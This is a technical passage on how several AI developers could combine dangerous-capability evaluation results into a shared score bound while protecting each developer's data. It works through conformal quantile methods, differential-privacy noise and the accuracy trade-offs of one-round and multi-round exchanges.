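So even the smallest of the six maxima covers about 98.8% of fresh results, and the developers would exclude only about the top 1.2% instead of the top 10% they wanted. Choosing a larger k doesn't help, because every other report is at least as high. Humbert and colleagues show that maxima can work in the limit of very many participants, with k equal to m(1 − α)ⁿ, rounded up. With 200 results each, k would still be 1, the smallest report, until there were about 1.4 billion developers.

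Another option is to average the reports, as Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer proposed in 2021. Each participant sends its ordinary conformal quantile, and the server takes the mean. Unlike a quantile, the mean shifts with a single extreme report. If the highest of the six reports above were 100 instead of 82, the mean would rise from 78.7 to 81.7.

Small samples make this worse. A participant with 10 scores needs the one at rank 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so it sends its maximum. The combined result is then an average of maxima, which a single outlier can change greatly. If each participant had only one score, the result would be the average of all the scores, and only half of a symmetrical distribution lies below its average.

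The more serious problem is that the coverage of an average depends on the distribution, so nobody can guarantee it in advance. In the 2024 paper, Humbert and colleagues give formulas for three distributions, which can be applied to the running example. If each of the six developers sends its 181st result, the average covers 90.05% of fresh results when scores are uniform and about 90.2% when they follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. Both figures meet the 90% target. Pass/fail results can fall short of it, because if fail counts as 0 and pass as 1, a single report of 0 pulls the average below 1, and the bound then misses every fresh pass. When 12% of attempts pass, the average of six reports still covers about 92%, but the average of 20 reports covers only about 88%. Averaging might well work for six developers, but they could not promise 90% coverage without knowing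 the distribution they were trying to keep private.

### Tests on synthetic and public data

Humbert and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data that included occasional extreme values. They split 1,000 calibration points among 50 holders, 20 each, aimed for 90% coverage, and checked the prediction ranges on 5,000 new points. The ranges were almost identical to those from pooled data. Averaging the local quantiles gave much wider ranges, probably because of the extreme values.

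They then used five public datasets, on protein structure, bicycle hire, crime in US communities, school achievement in Tennessee and the strength of concrete. They split each dataset at random 20 times, using 40% of the data to fit a model, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing. They divided the calibration data in two ways, among 40 to 100 holders with 10 points each and among 10 holders with 40 to 100 points each. They also tried three kinds of predictive model.

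On average, coverage was slightly above the 90% target in both arrangements. Coverage and range width were close to those from pooled data, though coverage varied a little more from split to split. Averaging gave higher coverage and wider ranges on every dataset.

The 2024 paper repeated the comparison with 50 splits per dataset and different settings. Averaging reached 90% on average for all five datasets, usually with much wider ranges than necessary. When the holders were few and large, as developers would be, it failed a stricter test on three datasets, which required reaching 90% in at least four-fifths of the splits.

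These experiments are good evidence that the mathematics works at realistic sample sizes. They are weaker evidence about competing companies, because the researchers divided one dataset at random among the holders, so every holder's data came from the same distribution, as the theorem requires.

### How far one published bound can be trusted

Like the 86% for the next-developer bound, the 90.03% is an average, here over all the sets of results that the six developers might have collected. The one bound they publish might cover 88% of fresh results or 92%, and nobody will know which. There is a 48% chance that it covers less than 90%. Pooling would not solve this, since the pooled bound also covers less than 90% almost half the time. An average guarantee would also allow a method that covers all fresh results nine times out of ten and none of them the tenth time.

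A conditional guarantee deals with this by limiting the miss rate of the bound actually published. In their 2023 paper, Humbert and colleagues proved that if ℓ × k ≥ (1 − α)mn, then with probability at least 1 − δ

miss rate ≤ α + √(ln(1/δ) / (2mn)).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. With 1,200 results, the last term is √(3.0/2,400), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the miss rate is at most 13.5%. For a developer working alone with 200 results, the term is √(3.0/400), or about 8.7 points, and the limit is 18.7%. The term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of results, so six times the data makes it about 2.4 times smaller.

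The condition on ℓ and k excludes the pair that the method normally picks. In the running example, ℓ × k must be at least 1,080, but 178 × 5 is only 890. With k = 5, the product reaches only 1,000 even if every developer sends its highest result. The coordinator must therefore take the largest report, and each developer must send its 180th result or higher. With ℓ = 180, average coverage rises to about 92.1%.

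This condition comes from how results are counted in the proof. If the bound is the fifth smallest report, five developers each have at least 178 results at or below it, for a total of at least 890. The sixth developer surely also has many results below the bound, but they aren't included in the count.

The 2024 paper removes the problem by working out exactly how coverage varies from one set of results to another. Write F(r, N) for the distribution function of the r-th smallest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, and F⁻¹ for its inverse. If there are no ties, coverage is at least

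F⁻¹(ℓ, n) evaluated at the point F⁻¹(k, m)(β)

with probability exactly 1 − β. (With ties, the probability is at least that.) The inner function accounts for which of the m reports the coordinator takes, and the outer one for which of its n results each developer sends. Standard statistical software can evaluate both in a fraction of a second.

For ℓ = 180 and k = 6, the more cautious 2023 theorem allows a miss rate of up to 13.5% at 95% confidence, while the exact 2024 formula gives a maximum of about 9.7%. With these settings, the developers could therefore be 95% sure of covering 90%. Using ℓ = 185 and k = 3 is slightly better, giving the same assurance with an average coverage of 91.8% instead of 92.1%.

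### What pooling buys

The exact formula also lets us fairly compare one developer alone, six developers in one round, and six developers who pool everything. The figures are calculated for the running example, assuming identical distributions and no ties.

| | One developer, 200 results | Six developers, one round | Six developers, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks for 90% coverage on average | 181st | 178th, then 5th report | 1,081st |
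| Coverage that this bound reaches with 95% confidence | 86.4% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Ranks for 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage | 188th | 185th, then 3rd report | 1,098th |
| Average coverage of that safer bound | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.4% |

The last row shows how far too high developers have to aim, on average, to be 95% confident of covering 90%. The excess is 3.5 points for a lone developer, 1.8 points for six developers in one round, and 1.4 points with pooled data. One round therefore achieves more than four fifths of the reduction that pooling would, although the coordinator sees six results instead of 1,200.

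In the running example, 83 results lie between the pooled bound of 80 and the top of the range at 90. If they are evenly spread, the safer bound would be about 85 for a developer alone, 83 in one round and 82 with pooled data. Going from one developer to six thus lowers the bound by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and the one-round restriction raises it by less than one point.

The same pattern holds in larger exchanges. The 2024 paper compares one round with pooling for 20 holders of 200 results each. When both methods are set to 90% average coverage, coverage typically varies by 0.60 percentage points in one round and 0.47 with pooled data. Humbert and colleagues also prove that, for the conditional guarantee, the excess coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mn) under both methods.

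However, a developer could get the full benefit of pooling by itself by running 1,200 tests instead of 200. If the six models had identical distributions of results, the exchange would only save each company the cost of the extra 1,000 tests. That saving could be worthwhile for trials with human novices or expert graders, where each result is expensive, but it is small for automated tests that are cheap to rerun.

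## Adding privacy noise inside each developer

In the method so far, each developer sends one of its real test results, which can reveal more than that one number. Suppose someone already knows 199 of a developer's 200 results, and the 177th and 178th smallest of those 199 are 79 and 80. If the developer then reports 79 as the 178th smallest of all 200, the missing result must be 79 or lower. If it reports 80, the missing result must be 80 or higher.

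Humbert and colleagues give a second version of the algorithm, in which each developer randomises its report before sending it. The coordinator compensates for the noise by asking for a higher result. The noise protects any single result but does little to hide how well the developer's model does overall.

### Choosing a score at random

The randomising step comes from *Private Prediction Sets* (2021), by Angelopoulos and colleagues, who designed it for a single data holder. The developer first sorts its results into bins and rounds each result up to the top of its bin. In the running example, the scores are already whole points from 1 to 100, so binning changes nothing.

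The developer then picks one bin at random, with much higher odds for bins near the quantile it is aiming at. This is an example of the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy that gives every possible answer a penalty and makes answers with high penalties exponentially less likely. If the developer is aiming at the quantile q, the penalty for bin b is

w_b = max{(number of results below b)/q, (number of results above b)/(1 − q)},

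and the developer reports bin b with a probability proportional to

exp(−ε w_b / 2Δ), where Δ = max{1/q, 1/(1 − q)}.

Changing one result alters each count by at most one, and so alters any penalty by at most Δ. Dividing by 2Δ therefore keeps the change in any bin's probability within a factor of e^ε, as differential privacy requires. (The 2 is there because a changed result also affects the total that the probabilities are divided by.)

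For example, take a developer in the running example with 48 results above 70, 20 above 80 and 6 above 90. It aims at its 180th smallest result, which is 80, so q is 0.9 and Δ is 10. At ε = 1, four of the 100 bins compare as follows:

| Bin | Results below | Results above | Penalty | Probability compared with bin 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 149 | 48 | 480 | 0.0000008 |
| 80 | 177 | 20 | 200 | 1 |
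| 90 | 193 | 6 | 214 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 199 | 0 | 221 | 0.35 |

The developer will almost never report 70, but it is about a third as likely to report 100 as it is to report 80, the correct answer. This is because the rule divides the number of results above an answer by 0.1 and the number below it by 0.9, so an answer one rank too low gets nine times the penalty of an answer one rank too high.

If the results are spread evenly within each ten-point range, about a third of the developer's reports will be above 90 and fewer than 3% will be below 80. If six such developers each send a report and the coordinator publishes the fifth smallest as the bound, it will typically be in the low 90s, even before anyone asks for a higher result to compensate for the noise.

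At a 90% target, the average overshoot is about 18/ε ranks, provided there are enough ranks above the target. A developer with 200 results has only 20, so at ε = 1 the noise can move its report almost anywhere between the 80th and 100th percentiles. A developer with 2,400 results has 240, and the same overshoot shifts coverage by less than one percentage point.

### Asking for a higher result

Although low reports are unlikely, they are possible, and a guarantee has to allow for them. If the coordinator wants each developer's ℓ-th smallest result, it asks the developers to aim ℓ_cor ranks higher, where

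ℓ_cor = ⌈(2/ε) log(B / (1 − (1 − γα)^(1/m)))⌉.

The outer brackets mean rounding up, and the logarithm is natural. As before, ε is the privacy level, m is the number of developers and α is the allowed miss rate. B is the number of bins. The new symbol γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the allowed miss rate to reserve for unfavorable noise.

With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the developers accept a 1% chance that noise pulls the published bound too low. The calculation for the running example then goes as follows:

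1. Each developer's own chance of reporting too low a score must be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/6), or about 0.167%. All six reports are then high enough with probability at least 99%.
2. Dividing the 100 bins by 0.00167 gives about 59,700, whose logarithm is 11.0.
3. Multiplying by 2/ε gives 22.0 at ε = 1, 4.4 at ε = 5 and 2.2 at ε = 10. After rounding up, the corrections are 22, 5 and 3 ranks.

The coordinator also has to choose ℓ and k for a slightly higher coverage than 90%, because the noise may spoil the bound 1% of the time. The new target is 0.9/0.99, or 90.9%, since 99% of 90.9% is 90%. The best pair is ℓ = 180 and k = 5, compared with 178 and 5 without noise. Adding the correction to 180 gives the rank that each developer must aim at:

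| ε | Correction in ranks | Rank to aim at, out of 200 | Results each developer needs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 220 | 400th | 2,200 |
| 1 | 22 | 202nd | 220 |
| 5 | 5 | 185th | 50 |
| 10 | 3 | 183rd | 30 |

At ε = 1, the coordinator asks for the 202nd smallest of 200 results, which does not exist. Changing γ doesn't help, because a smaller γ lowers the coverage target but raises the correction, and a larger one does the reverse. For any γ, and whichever report the coordinator takes, the developers have to aim at the 200th result or beyond. Aiming at the 200th makes q equal to 1, so the penalty formula divides by zero. The only safe report left is 100, the top of the scale, which is uninformative.

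The last column of the table follows from the number of results above a developer's target, which is about αn for a 1 − α quantile. The correction must be smaller than this number, so n must be greater than ℓ_cor/α. For a 90% bound at ε = 1, this is 22/0.1, or about 220 results per developer. A 95% bound needs about 480 and a 99% bound about 2,700. These are the minimums for getting any bound below the maximum, and a useful bound would take several times as many.

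Using fewer bins helps only a little, because the correction depends on B only through a logarithm. At ε = 1, using 10 bins instead of 100 reduces the correction from 22 ranks to 18, but every score is then rounded up to the next multiple of ten. With 1,000 bins, the correction rises to 27 ranks.

At ε = 5 and ε = 10 the method does produce a bound. In the running example it would typically be around 90 at ε = 5 and in the mid-80s at ε = 10, compared with 80 without noise. But a developer working alone could already be 95% confident of a bound of about 85 without sending anything. Joining the exchange at ε = 5 would therefore give it a worse bound than staying out. At ε = 10 the bound would be about as good, but the privacy guarantee would be very weak, because one result could change the probability of a message by a factor of up to 22,000.

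### What happened in tests

Humbert and colleagues tested the private version at almost exactly this scale, with five data holders, 200 results each and 100 bins. They used two of their public datasets, on protein structure and bicycle hire, and split each at random 20 times. They set a 90% target and tried ε = 10, 5 and 1.

Average coverage met the target in every case, as the theorem guarantees. But the bounds quickly became too conservative as ε fell, and Humbert and colleagues suggest that the corrections may be stronger than necessary. They expect much better results if the participants also use shuffling or secure aggregation, which hide who sent which message.

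The test was slightly easier than a real exchange in one respect. Humbert and colleagues set the top of the scale to the largest score in the data, which would reveal a result in practice. Developers using a fixed scale from 1 to 100 would avoid that problem.

The proof requires all six reports to be high enough, but only two need to be if the coordinator takes the fifth smallest. Using this would reduce the correction at ε = 1 from 22 ranks to 20, so the developers would aim at the 200th result instead of the 202nd, which is still no use to them. The lopsided penalty does more harm than the correction, and it would remain even if the correction were zero.

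Later tests of the same mechanism with a single data holder show that its accuracy depends heavily on the amount of data. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (Romanus and Molinari, 2025) simulated a task with two possible answers, in which the method returns a set of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. At ε = 1 and with 240 results for setting the bound, the sets included the right answer 99.9% of the time, but only because they nearly always contained both answers. With 2,400 results, that rate fell to 92.2%, and relaxing the privacy to ε = 10 lowered it to 90.2%.

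This also explains why *Private Prediction Sets* reached the more optimistic conclusion that privacy at this stage makes little difference. A correction of 22 ranks is 11 percentage points for a developer with 200 results. With 30,000 results, the number Romanus and Molinari used in a test on photographs, it is less than 0.1 percentage points.

A much smaller correction may be possible. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction*, propose one of 2/ε ranks, which is 2 ranks at ε = 1 instead of 22. With a 90% target and 200 results, a developer would aim at its 182nd. However, their coverage guarantee needs two extra assumptions:

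- the random choice of bin must not favour low bounds on average;
- each bound that the mechanism might choose must have a true miss rate close to the one that the data suggest.

The first assumption is plausible, because the mechanism strongly favours high bounds. The second is harder to rely on with 200 results, because the true miss rate can easily differ from the observed one by two percentage points. Wu and colleagues also studied only one data holder, so nobody has shown that the smaller correction works when a coordinator combines several reports. A smaller correction also would not stop the noise from overshooting by 18 ranks.

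Another approach uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that are unlikely to be large by chance. In a test on detecting phishing websites, *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) found that private prediction sets were soon almost as small as non-private ones, even at low ε. The test used a different definition of privacy, so its ε values are not directly comparable with those above.

There seems to have been little work on improving the private one-round method. In *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026) review research that builds on Humbert and colleagues' work. They describe methods for participants whose data differ, for participants who send false reports and for networks without a central coordinator, but mention no better private version.

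### Counting results above a threshold

The developers could avoid most of these problems by publishing a danger share instead of a 90% bound. Each would then only have to count its results above the agreed threshold and send a noisy version of that count.

Changing one result changes a developer's count by at most one, so the developer can protect each result by adding noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 results, and the noisy count is within three results of the true count 95% of the time.

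Suppose the six developers have 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 12 results above 90. After adding noise, they might send 2.7, 3.9, 5.4, 7.1, 7.6 and 11.6. The coordinator adds these up to get 38.3 and divides by 1,200, which gives a danger share of 3.2%. The true share is 36/1,200, or 3.0%.

The noise in the total has a standard deviation of √6 × √2, or about 3.5 results, which is 0.3 percentage points of the pooled share. If the true long-run rate is 3%, the share among 1,200 results already varies by about 0.5 points from one set of tests to another by chance. The noise raises the overall uncertainty to only about 0.6 points.

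It matters a great deal, though, that each developer counts its results before adding noise. Suppose randomised response were applied to the question "above 90?" for each result separately, as if 1,200 people each held one result and trusted nobody. At ε = 1, the noise in the pooled share would then have a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, nearly ten times as much. A true share of 3.0% could easily be estimated as 6%, or as less than zero.

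| ε | Noise in the share, added once per developer | Noise in the share, each result randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 points | 28.9 points |
| 1 | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 0.06 points | 0.24 points |

Both methods protect each result equally well from the coordinator. Randomising every result would also protect it from the developer's own staff, but they have already seen it.

The drawback of a threshold is that someone has to choose it before seeing the data. If the developers choose 80, they will learn that about 9.9% of their results are higher, so 80 is almost exactly the 90% bound they wanted. If they choose 60, they will get an accurate estimate of the share of results above 60, which is less useful for finding that bound.

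They could hedge by counting results in several score bands. Suppose each developer sends 20 noisy counts, one for each five-point band. Changing one result can now lower one count and raise another, so each count needs twice as much noise. To estimate the share above 80, the coordinator adds up the counts for the top four bands from all six developers. The noise in that share has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, or about 14 results. If the coordinator allows a margin of 23 results for the noise, it will usually publish 85 as the 90% bound.

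A table of noisy counts would give a usable bound at ε = 1, where the private quantile-of-quantiles method gives none. But the bands should not be too narrow. With 100 one-point bands, the coordinator would have to add up 20 noisy counts from each developer to estimate the share above 80, and the noise in that share would rise to 2.6 points.

### Using more rounds

If each participant holds only one result, limiting the exchange to one round makes the estimate less accurate. *Lightweight Protocols for Distributed Private Quantile Estimation* (Aamand, Boninsegna and colleagues, 2025) examines how many such participants a coordinator needs to estimate a quantile to within a rank error η. If the coordinator can choose each question based on earlier answers, the number grows in proportion to log B/(ε²η²). If it must fix all its questions in advance, the number grows at least as fast as log²B/(ε²η²),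 apart from a factor that depends on η.

The extra factor of log B is about 22 for a scale with 2³² values, but less than 5 for one with 100. The theorem covers only large values of B, so the figure for 100 values is only a guide. The theorem also does not apply directly to AI developers, because each can look at all 200 of its own results before adding noise.

*Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a multi-round method that uses the halving search (seven questions for 100 bins), with participants answering by randomised response.

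Cai, Hu and Wu (2025) use many more rounds in *Federated Learning of Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy*, which they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each participant starts with a guess at the quantile and improves it one result at a time:

1. The participant checks whether its next result is above the current guess.
2. With probability r it uses the true answer, and otherwise it replaces the answer with a coin flip.
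3. It moves the guess up if the answer is "above" and down if not. The sizes of the two steps depend on r and on the target quantile, so that the moves balance out when the guess is correct.
4. From time to time the coordinator averages all the guesses and sends the average back.

The privacy level is ε = log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), so at ε = 1 participants use the true answer 46% of the time. Participants use each result only once, so the privacy losses do not add up over the rounds.

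Cai and colleagues tested the method with ten participants, each with 10,000 or 50,000 results. In one test, the participants estimated the median of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, using 10,000 results each and r = 0.25, which is about ε = 0.5. The average error was 0.013 when they communicated after every result and 0.25, or 19 times as large, when they communicated only once, at the end. Tuning may explain some of that gap, because Cai and colleagues used much smaller steps for the single-communication version.

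The gap was even wider when the participants' data had different averages. In one such test, where each participant had 50,000 results and r = 0.9, Cai and colleagues computed a 95% confidence interval for the 80% quantile in each of 1,000 runs. None of the intervals contained the true value when participants communicated once, while all of them did when participants communicated after every result.

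Six developers with 200 results each would run out of data after 200 steps, and the smallest of these tests used 50 times as many steps. Even if the guesses settled within 200 steps, the developers would still be randomising every result separately. At ε = 1, Cai and colleagues' formula for the long-run error gives a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points in rank, so a bound meant to cover 90% of results might well cover 87% or 93%.

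The developers could instead run the seven-question search with noisy counts. Splitting a total of ε = 1 over the seven questions would add about 2.0 points of noise to each pooled answer, compared with 1.2 points at a threshold of 80 for the single table of 20 noisy counts. So for a few developers with a few hundred results each, counting before adding noise improves accuracy much more than extra rounds do.

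## Hiding a developer's whole score

The noise in the private quantile and the noisy counts protects each result individually. This suits a hospital, where each record belongs to a patient, but an AI developer usually worries that a rival will learn how capable its model is overall. Even if each of 200 results is well protected, together they can still reveal the model's overall score.

### Two guarantees called "local"

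Result-level privacy protects each of a developer's 200 results individually. Developer-level privacy protects all 200 together, so a developer averaging 48 must be almost as likely to send any given message as one averaging 70.

Researchers call both guarantees "local" when the data holder adds the noise itself. Humbert and colleagues describe their private algorithm as locally differentially private, but their definition compares datasets that differ in a single data point, so it is a result-level guarantee. In *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy*, Kent, Berrett and Yu (2024) define both, calling the result-level guarantee "event-level" and the whole-score guarantee "user-level". A proposal that promised developers "local differential privacy at ε = 1" could mean either, and the two are very different.

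The result-level version comes from work on hospitals, banks and schools. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, assume that patients trust their own hospital but not the coordinator or the other hospitals. The full set of messages a hospital sends must be about as likely as it would have been if any one of its records had been different, whatever the other hospitals send. They reserve "local" for a stricter case, in which patients randomise their own data before the hospital sees it. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited*, point out that the two cases coincide when each data holder has only one record.

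Lowy and Razaviyayn considered protecting each hospital's entire dataset as one unit and decided against it, because the sensitive information belongs to the patients. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, add several practical objections:

- Hiding a whole holder costs more accuracy when there are few holders. Large systems can reduce the cost by drawing a random subset of participants each round, but a small group usually needs everyone every time.
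- Holders in different jurisdictions may need different levels of privacy, while many existing methods set one level for all.
- Hiding a large dataset as a single unit may be stricter than anyone needs.

The argument about patients does not apply to AI developers, because the secret here belongs to the company itself. The argument about accuracy still applies, and with six developers, there are fewer holders than in any of Liu and colleagues' experiments, which had between 9 and 139.

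### What result-level noise leaves exposed

Since developers never send transcripts or elicitation methods, the main thing left to hide is the developer score, above all for an unreleased model.

Suppose each developer sends its average over 200 results, with Laplace noise at ε = 1. One result can move the average by at most 99/200, or about half a point, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 points is enough. A noisy count of passed tasks reveals the pass rate to within the same 0.7 points. In the running example, where the true averages are 48, 52, 55, 61, 64 and 70, the coordinator could put all six developers in the right order about 99% of the time. Anthropic's Model 2 was eight points ahead of the better of two Mythos models on one internal test, and this much noise would not hide such a lead.

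A rival who sees the noisy score knows nearly as much about the model's true ability as the developer does. Chance in the choice of tasks obscures that ability more than the privacy noise does, with a standard error of 3.5 points for a pass rate near 50% on 200 tasks, but it leaves the developer equally uncertain. Running more tests reveals more to the rival, because with 2,000 results each one affects the score a tenth as much as with 200, and the privacy noise shrinks to 0.07 points.

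The formal guarantee weakens in the same way. Changing one of a developer's results can multiply the probability of a message by up to e^ε, so changing k results can multiply it by up to e^(kε). This rule is called group privacy, and Lowy and Razaviyayn use it to show that a guarantee of ε for one record becomes nε for a holder with n records. For all 200 results, the limit is e^(200ε), which at ε = 1 is a number with 87 digits. Even developers that pass 60% and 65% of their tasks differ by ten results, which at ε = 1 gives a limit of about 22,000, so a single message could reveal which of the two sent it.

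Developers can also use the rule in reverse, protecting each result at ε = 1/k to hide differences of up to k results at ε = 1. *ULDP-FL* (2023) lists a variant that protects any group of up to k records. The table shows how dividing ε by k affects the share of results above an agreed threshold, calculated for the running example.

| Largest difference hidden at ε = 1 | Noise in one developer's share | Noise in the pooled share |
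|---|---|---|
| 1 result (0.5 points) | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 results (5 points) | 7 points | 2.9 points |
| 20 results (10 points) | 14 points | 5.8 points |
| 44 results (22 points) | 31 points | 12.7 points |
| All 200 results | 141 points | 58 points |

Hiding five-point leads may be a reasonable compromise if about half of all results lie above the threshold, since an error of 2.9 points is small relative to 50%. If only 3% of results lie above it, the error would be about as large as the share being estimated. Hiding a 22-point difference, the gap between the best and worst developers in the example, allows only a rough estimate even when the share is near 50%.

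### Six yes-or-no answers

A developer that wants to hide all its data is better off sending less. In randomised response, it sends a single yes-or-no answer that summarises all its data, so the privacy guarantee covers the data as a whole.

Suppose the coordinator asks whether each developer's overall score is above 60, and three of the six scores are. At ε = 1, the corrected count has a typical error of 2.35 developers, or 39 percentage points. The estimate equals the true 50% in only 36% of exchanges. In the rest, it is off by at least 36 points, because one "yes" too many raises it to 86% and one too few lowers it to 14%.

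The noise falls with the square root of the number of developers, so reducing it to 10 points would take about 92 of them. The alternative is to accept a larger ε.

| ε | Noise with six developers | Chance that all six messages are true | Developers needed for 10 points of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 points | 6% | about 390 |
| 1 | 39 points | 15% | about 92 |
| 2 | 17 points | 47% | about 18 |
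| 3 | 9.6 points | 75% | about 6 |
| 5 | 3.4 points | 96% | 1 |

No setting of ε gives six developers both a useful estimate and much secrecy. At ε = 5 the estimate is good, but each answer is 99.3% likely to be true, so the coordinator almost certainly knows which developers are above the threshold. At ε = 3 the estimate is rough, and the coordinator still has the whole list right three times out of four.

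Estimating a bound is harder still than answering a yes-or-no question. Kent and colleagues describe a voting method in which each participant marks "yes" for the bin that contains its answer and "no" for all the others, then flips each mark at random. The coordinator picks the bin with the most "yes" marks. Moving an answer from one bin to another changes two marks, so each mark gets half of ε, and at ε = 1 each mark has a 62% chance of staying unflipped. Even if all six developers knew the right bound exactly, the coordinator would find it only about 10% of the time with 100 bins, because at least one of the 99 wrong bins would usually get five or six "yes" marks by chance. With ten wide bins, the chance of finding the right one rises to about 40%.

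More testing would not help, because the developers in this calculation already know the answer. Kent and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of participants, the error cannot in general shrink to zero, however many results each of them holds. For estimating an average, their lower limit on the squared error is proportional to e^(−12nε²), where n is the number of participants. With six developers at ε = 1, that factor is e^(−72), which is practically zero. The theorem therefore establishes that some error must remain, but not how much for so small a group.

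### Lower bounds, and the price of a single round

Aamand and colleagues show that a cleverer message than randomised response can help only a little. When each participant holds one value, the number of participants must grow at least in proportion to log B/(ε²η²), for B bins and a rank error of η, even if the coordinator uses many rounds. This bound applies here because each developer reduces everything it has to one score and hides that score.

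The proof uses a distribution chosen to make the quantile hard to find. Most values lie at the two ends of the scale, and a small share, 4η, lies in a single bin between them, which contains the quantile. The coordinator needs an amount of information proportional to log B to identify that bin. Because of the noise, each answer can convey at most an amount proportional to ε²η², so the number of answers needed is proportional to log B/(ε²η²).

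Halving either ε or η therefore quadruples the number of participants needed. Randomised response to a fixed question behaves almost the same way. Its requirement of 92 developers rises to about 390 at ε = 0.5, or to about 370 if the noise has to be 5 points instead of 10. *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy* (2025) proves a similar limit for averages of two-valued answers when participants choose different values of ε, all at most 1. That limit depends on the sum of ε² over the participants, so a developer that insists on ε = 0.1 contributes a hundredth as much as one that accepts ε = 1.

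These theorems describe how the number of developers needed grows, but they are too loose to give that number for a small group. With 100 bins, ε close to 1 and a rank error of four points, the inequality in Aamand and colleagues' proof requires only about three developers. The figure of 92 comes from the randomised-response formula.

Even finding out which of two medians is higher can take hundreds of records. *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) uses real data to compare median salaries in two regions, querying randomised records one at a time until the difference is clear. In representative runs, this took 696 records at a truthful-response rate of 90% and 978 at a rate of 75%.

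**One round or many.** If the developers agree on a threshold in advance, one round works as well as many, since they have only one question to answer. A single round is a disadvantage when they want the coordinator to find a quantile. With many rounds, the coordinator can use earlier answers to focus later questions on scores near the quantile. In a single round, it has to spread its questions over the whole scale, so most of the answers are about scores far from the quantile.

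Aamand and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable when B is large. Because the questions in a one-round method are fixed, the coordinator can reuse the answers. It can add imaginary participants at the top or bottom of the scale to shift where the median falls among the real ones, and so estimate any other quantile from the same messages. A one-round method that finds one quantile can therefore recover the entire distribution, with some loss of accuracy and privacy. Earlier work had shown that recovering the distribution takes on the order of log²B participants instead of log B.

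The best one-round method they discuss needs even more participants, in proportion to log³B. It arranges the scale as a tree of ever narrower intervals and assigns each participant at random to one level of the tree, so each level has few participants. Aamand and colleagues compared it with their own many-round method on 2,500 simulated participants and a scale of 262,144 values. They counted a run as a success if the estimate's rank was within four percentage points of the median's. The many-round method succeeded far more often at every ε they tried, from 0.1 to 5, and 2,500 participants were too few for the one-round method to produce a meaningful median.

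The gap should be much smaller on a scale of 100 bins, where the extra factor of log B is less than 5. The theorem also divides the requirement by the fourth power of log(1/η), which is about 28 for a rank error of 10 points. As the theorem stands, this division more than cancels the extra factor, but Aamand and colleagues think it is an artefact of their proof. The number of rounds is not the developers' main problem, because six developers answering once each would supply only six answers however many rounds they allowed, and at ε = 1 each answer would be wrong 27% of the time.

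### Repeating the exchange for new models

A joint bound soon goes out of date, so developers would want to repeat the exchange as they release new models. Under result-level privacy, they can do this with little additional privacy loss, because each new model produces new results, and each result keeps its original guarantee of ε = 1 if it enters only one exchange. Liu and colleagues explain that a holder loses privacy when it queries its data, not when it takes part in an exchange. A developer could therefore send the same noisy message to a second coordinator without losing more privacy, but would lose more if it computed a new message from the same results.

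Developer-level privacy covers everything a developer holds, including its later models, so the privacy losses from successive exchanges add up. Four exchanges a year at ε = 1 come to ε = 4 after one year and ε = 8 after two. If a developer stays above the threshold throughout and happens to send "yes" five times in a row, an observer who began at even odds would now put the odds that it is above the threshold at 148 to 1, or 99.3%, the same as after a single "yes" at ε = 5. To keep a whole year within ε = 1, each of the four answers would have to use ε = 0.25, which would raise the noise in each estimate from 39 points to 163.

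A developer could resend its old noisy answer until its true answer changed, so the repeats would reveal nothing new. But if an observer knew this rule, a different message would prove that the developer had crossed the threshold since the last exchange, and a company may want to hide exactly when it made an advance.

The developers might instead define the protected unit as everything about one model. Each model would then have its own ε, and the formal losses would not add up in the same way. In practice, this would protect a company less than it seems to, because if its spring model was above the threshold, its summer model probably will be too. The observer could therefore still combine the answers as before.

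### When one result is the secret

Result-level privacy makes most sense when each result describes a real person, as a hospital's records do. In a trial where novices attempt the steps of a simulated biological attack, a novice may not want anyone outside the company to know how well the attempt went. The novice has to trust the developer, which ran the trial, but has no reason to trust the coordinator or five other companies. The developers would lose very little accuracy by protecting each result at ε = 1.

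The privacy guarantee would still have to hold for each person, not just each result. If each novice attempts five tasks, five results describe the same person, so by group privacy a guarantee of ε = 1 per result is only ε = 5 for the novice. Liu and colleagues raise the same problem with students who enrol twice at one school. Protecting each result at ε = 0.2 restores ε = 1 for the novice, but raises the noise in the pooled share from 0.3 to about 1.4 points.

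A single result can also be sensitive for the company or the public, for example if a model breaks into widely used software through an unpatched flaw. A contractor who knew the other 199 results could work out from an exact total that the attack had succeeded. With noise at ε = 1, a contractor who initially thought success and failure equally likely would end up at most 73% sure that it had.

That protection assumes that only one result depends on the flaw. If all six developers' models exploit it, six results give evidence of the same fact, and the combined guarantee may be as weak as ε = 6. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem with people who hold credit cards at several banks. No bank knows which others have records of the same customer, so none can work out that customer's total exposure. Developers who kept their results secret from one another would likewise be unable to tell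 how many of those results depended on the flaw.

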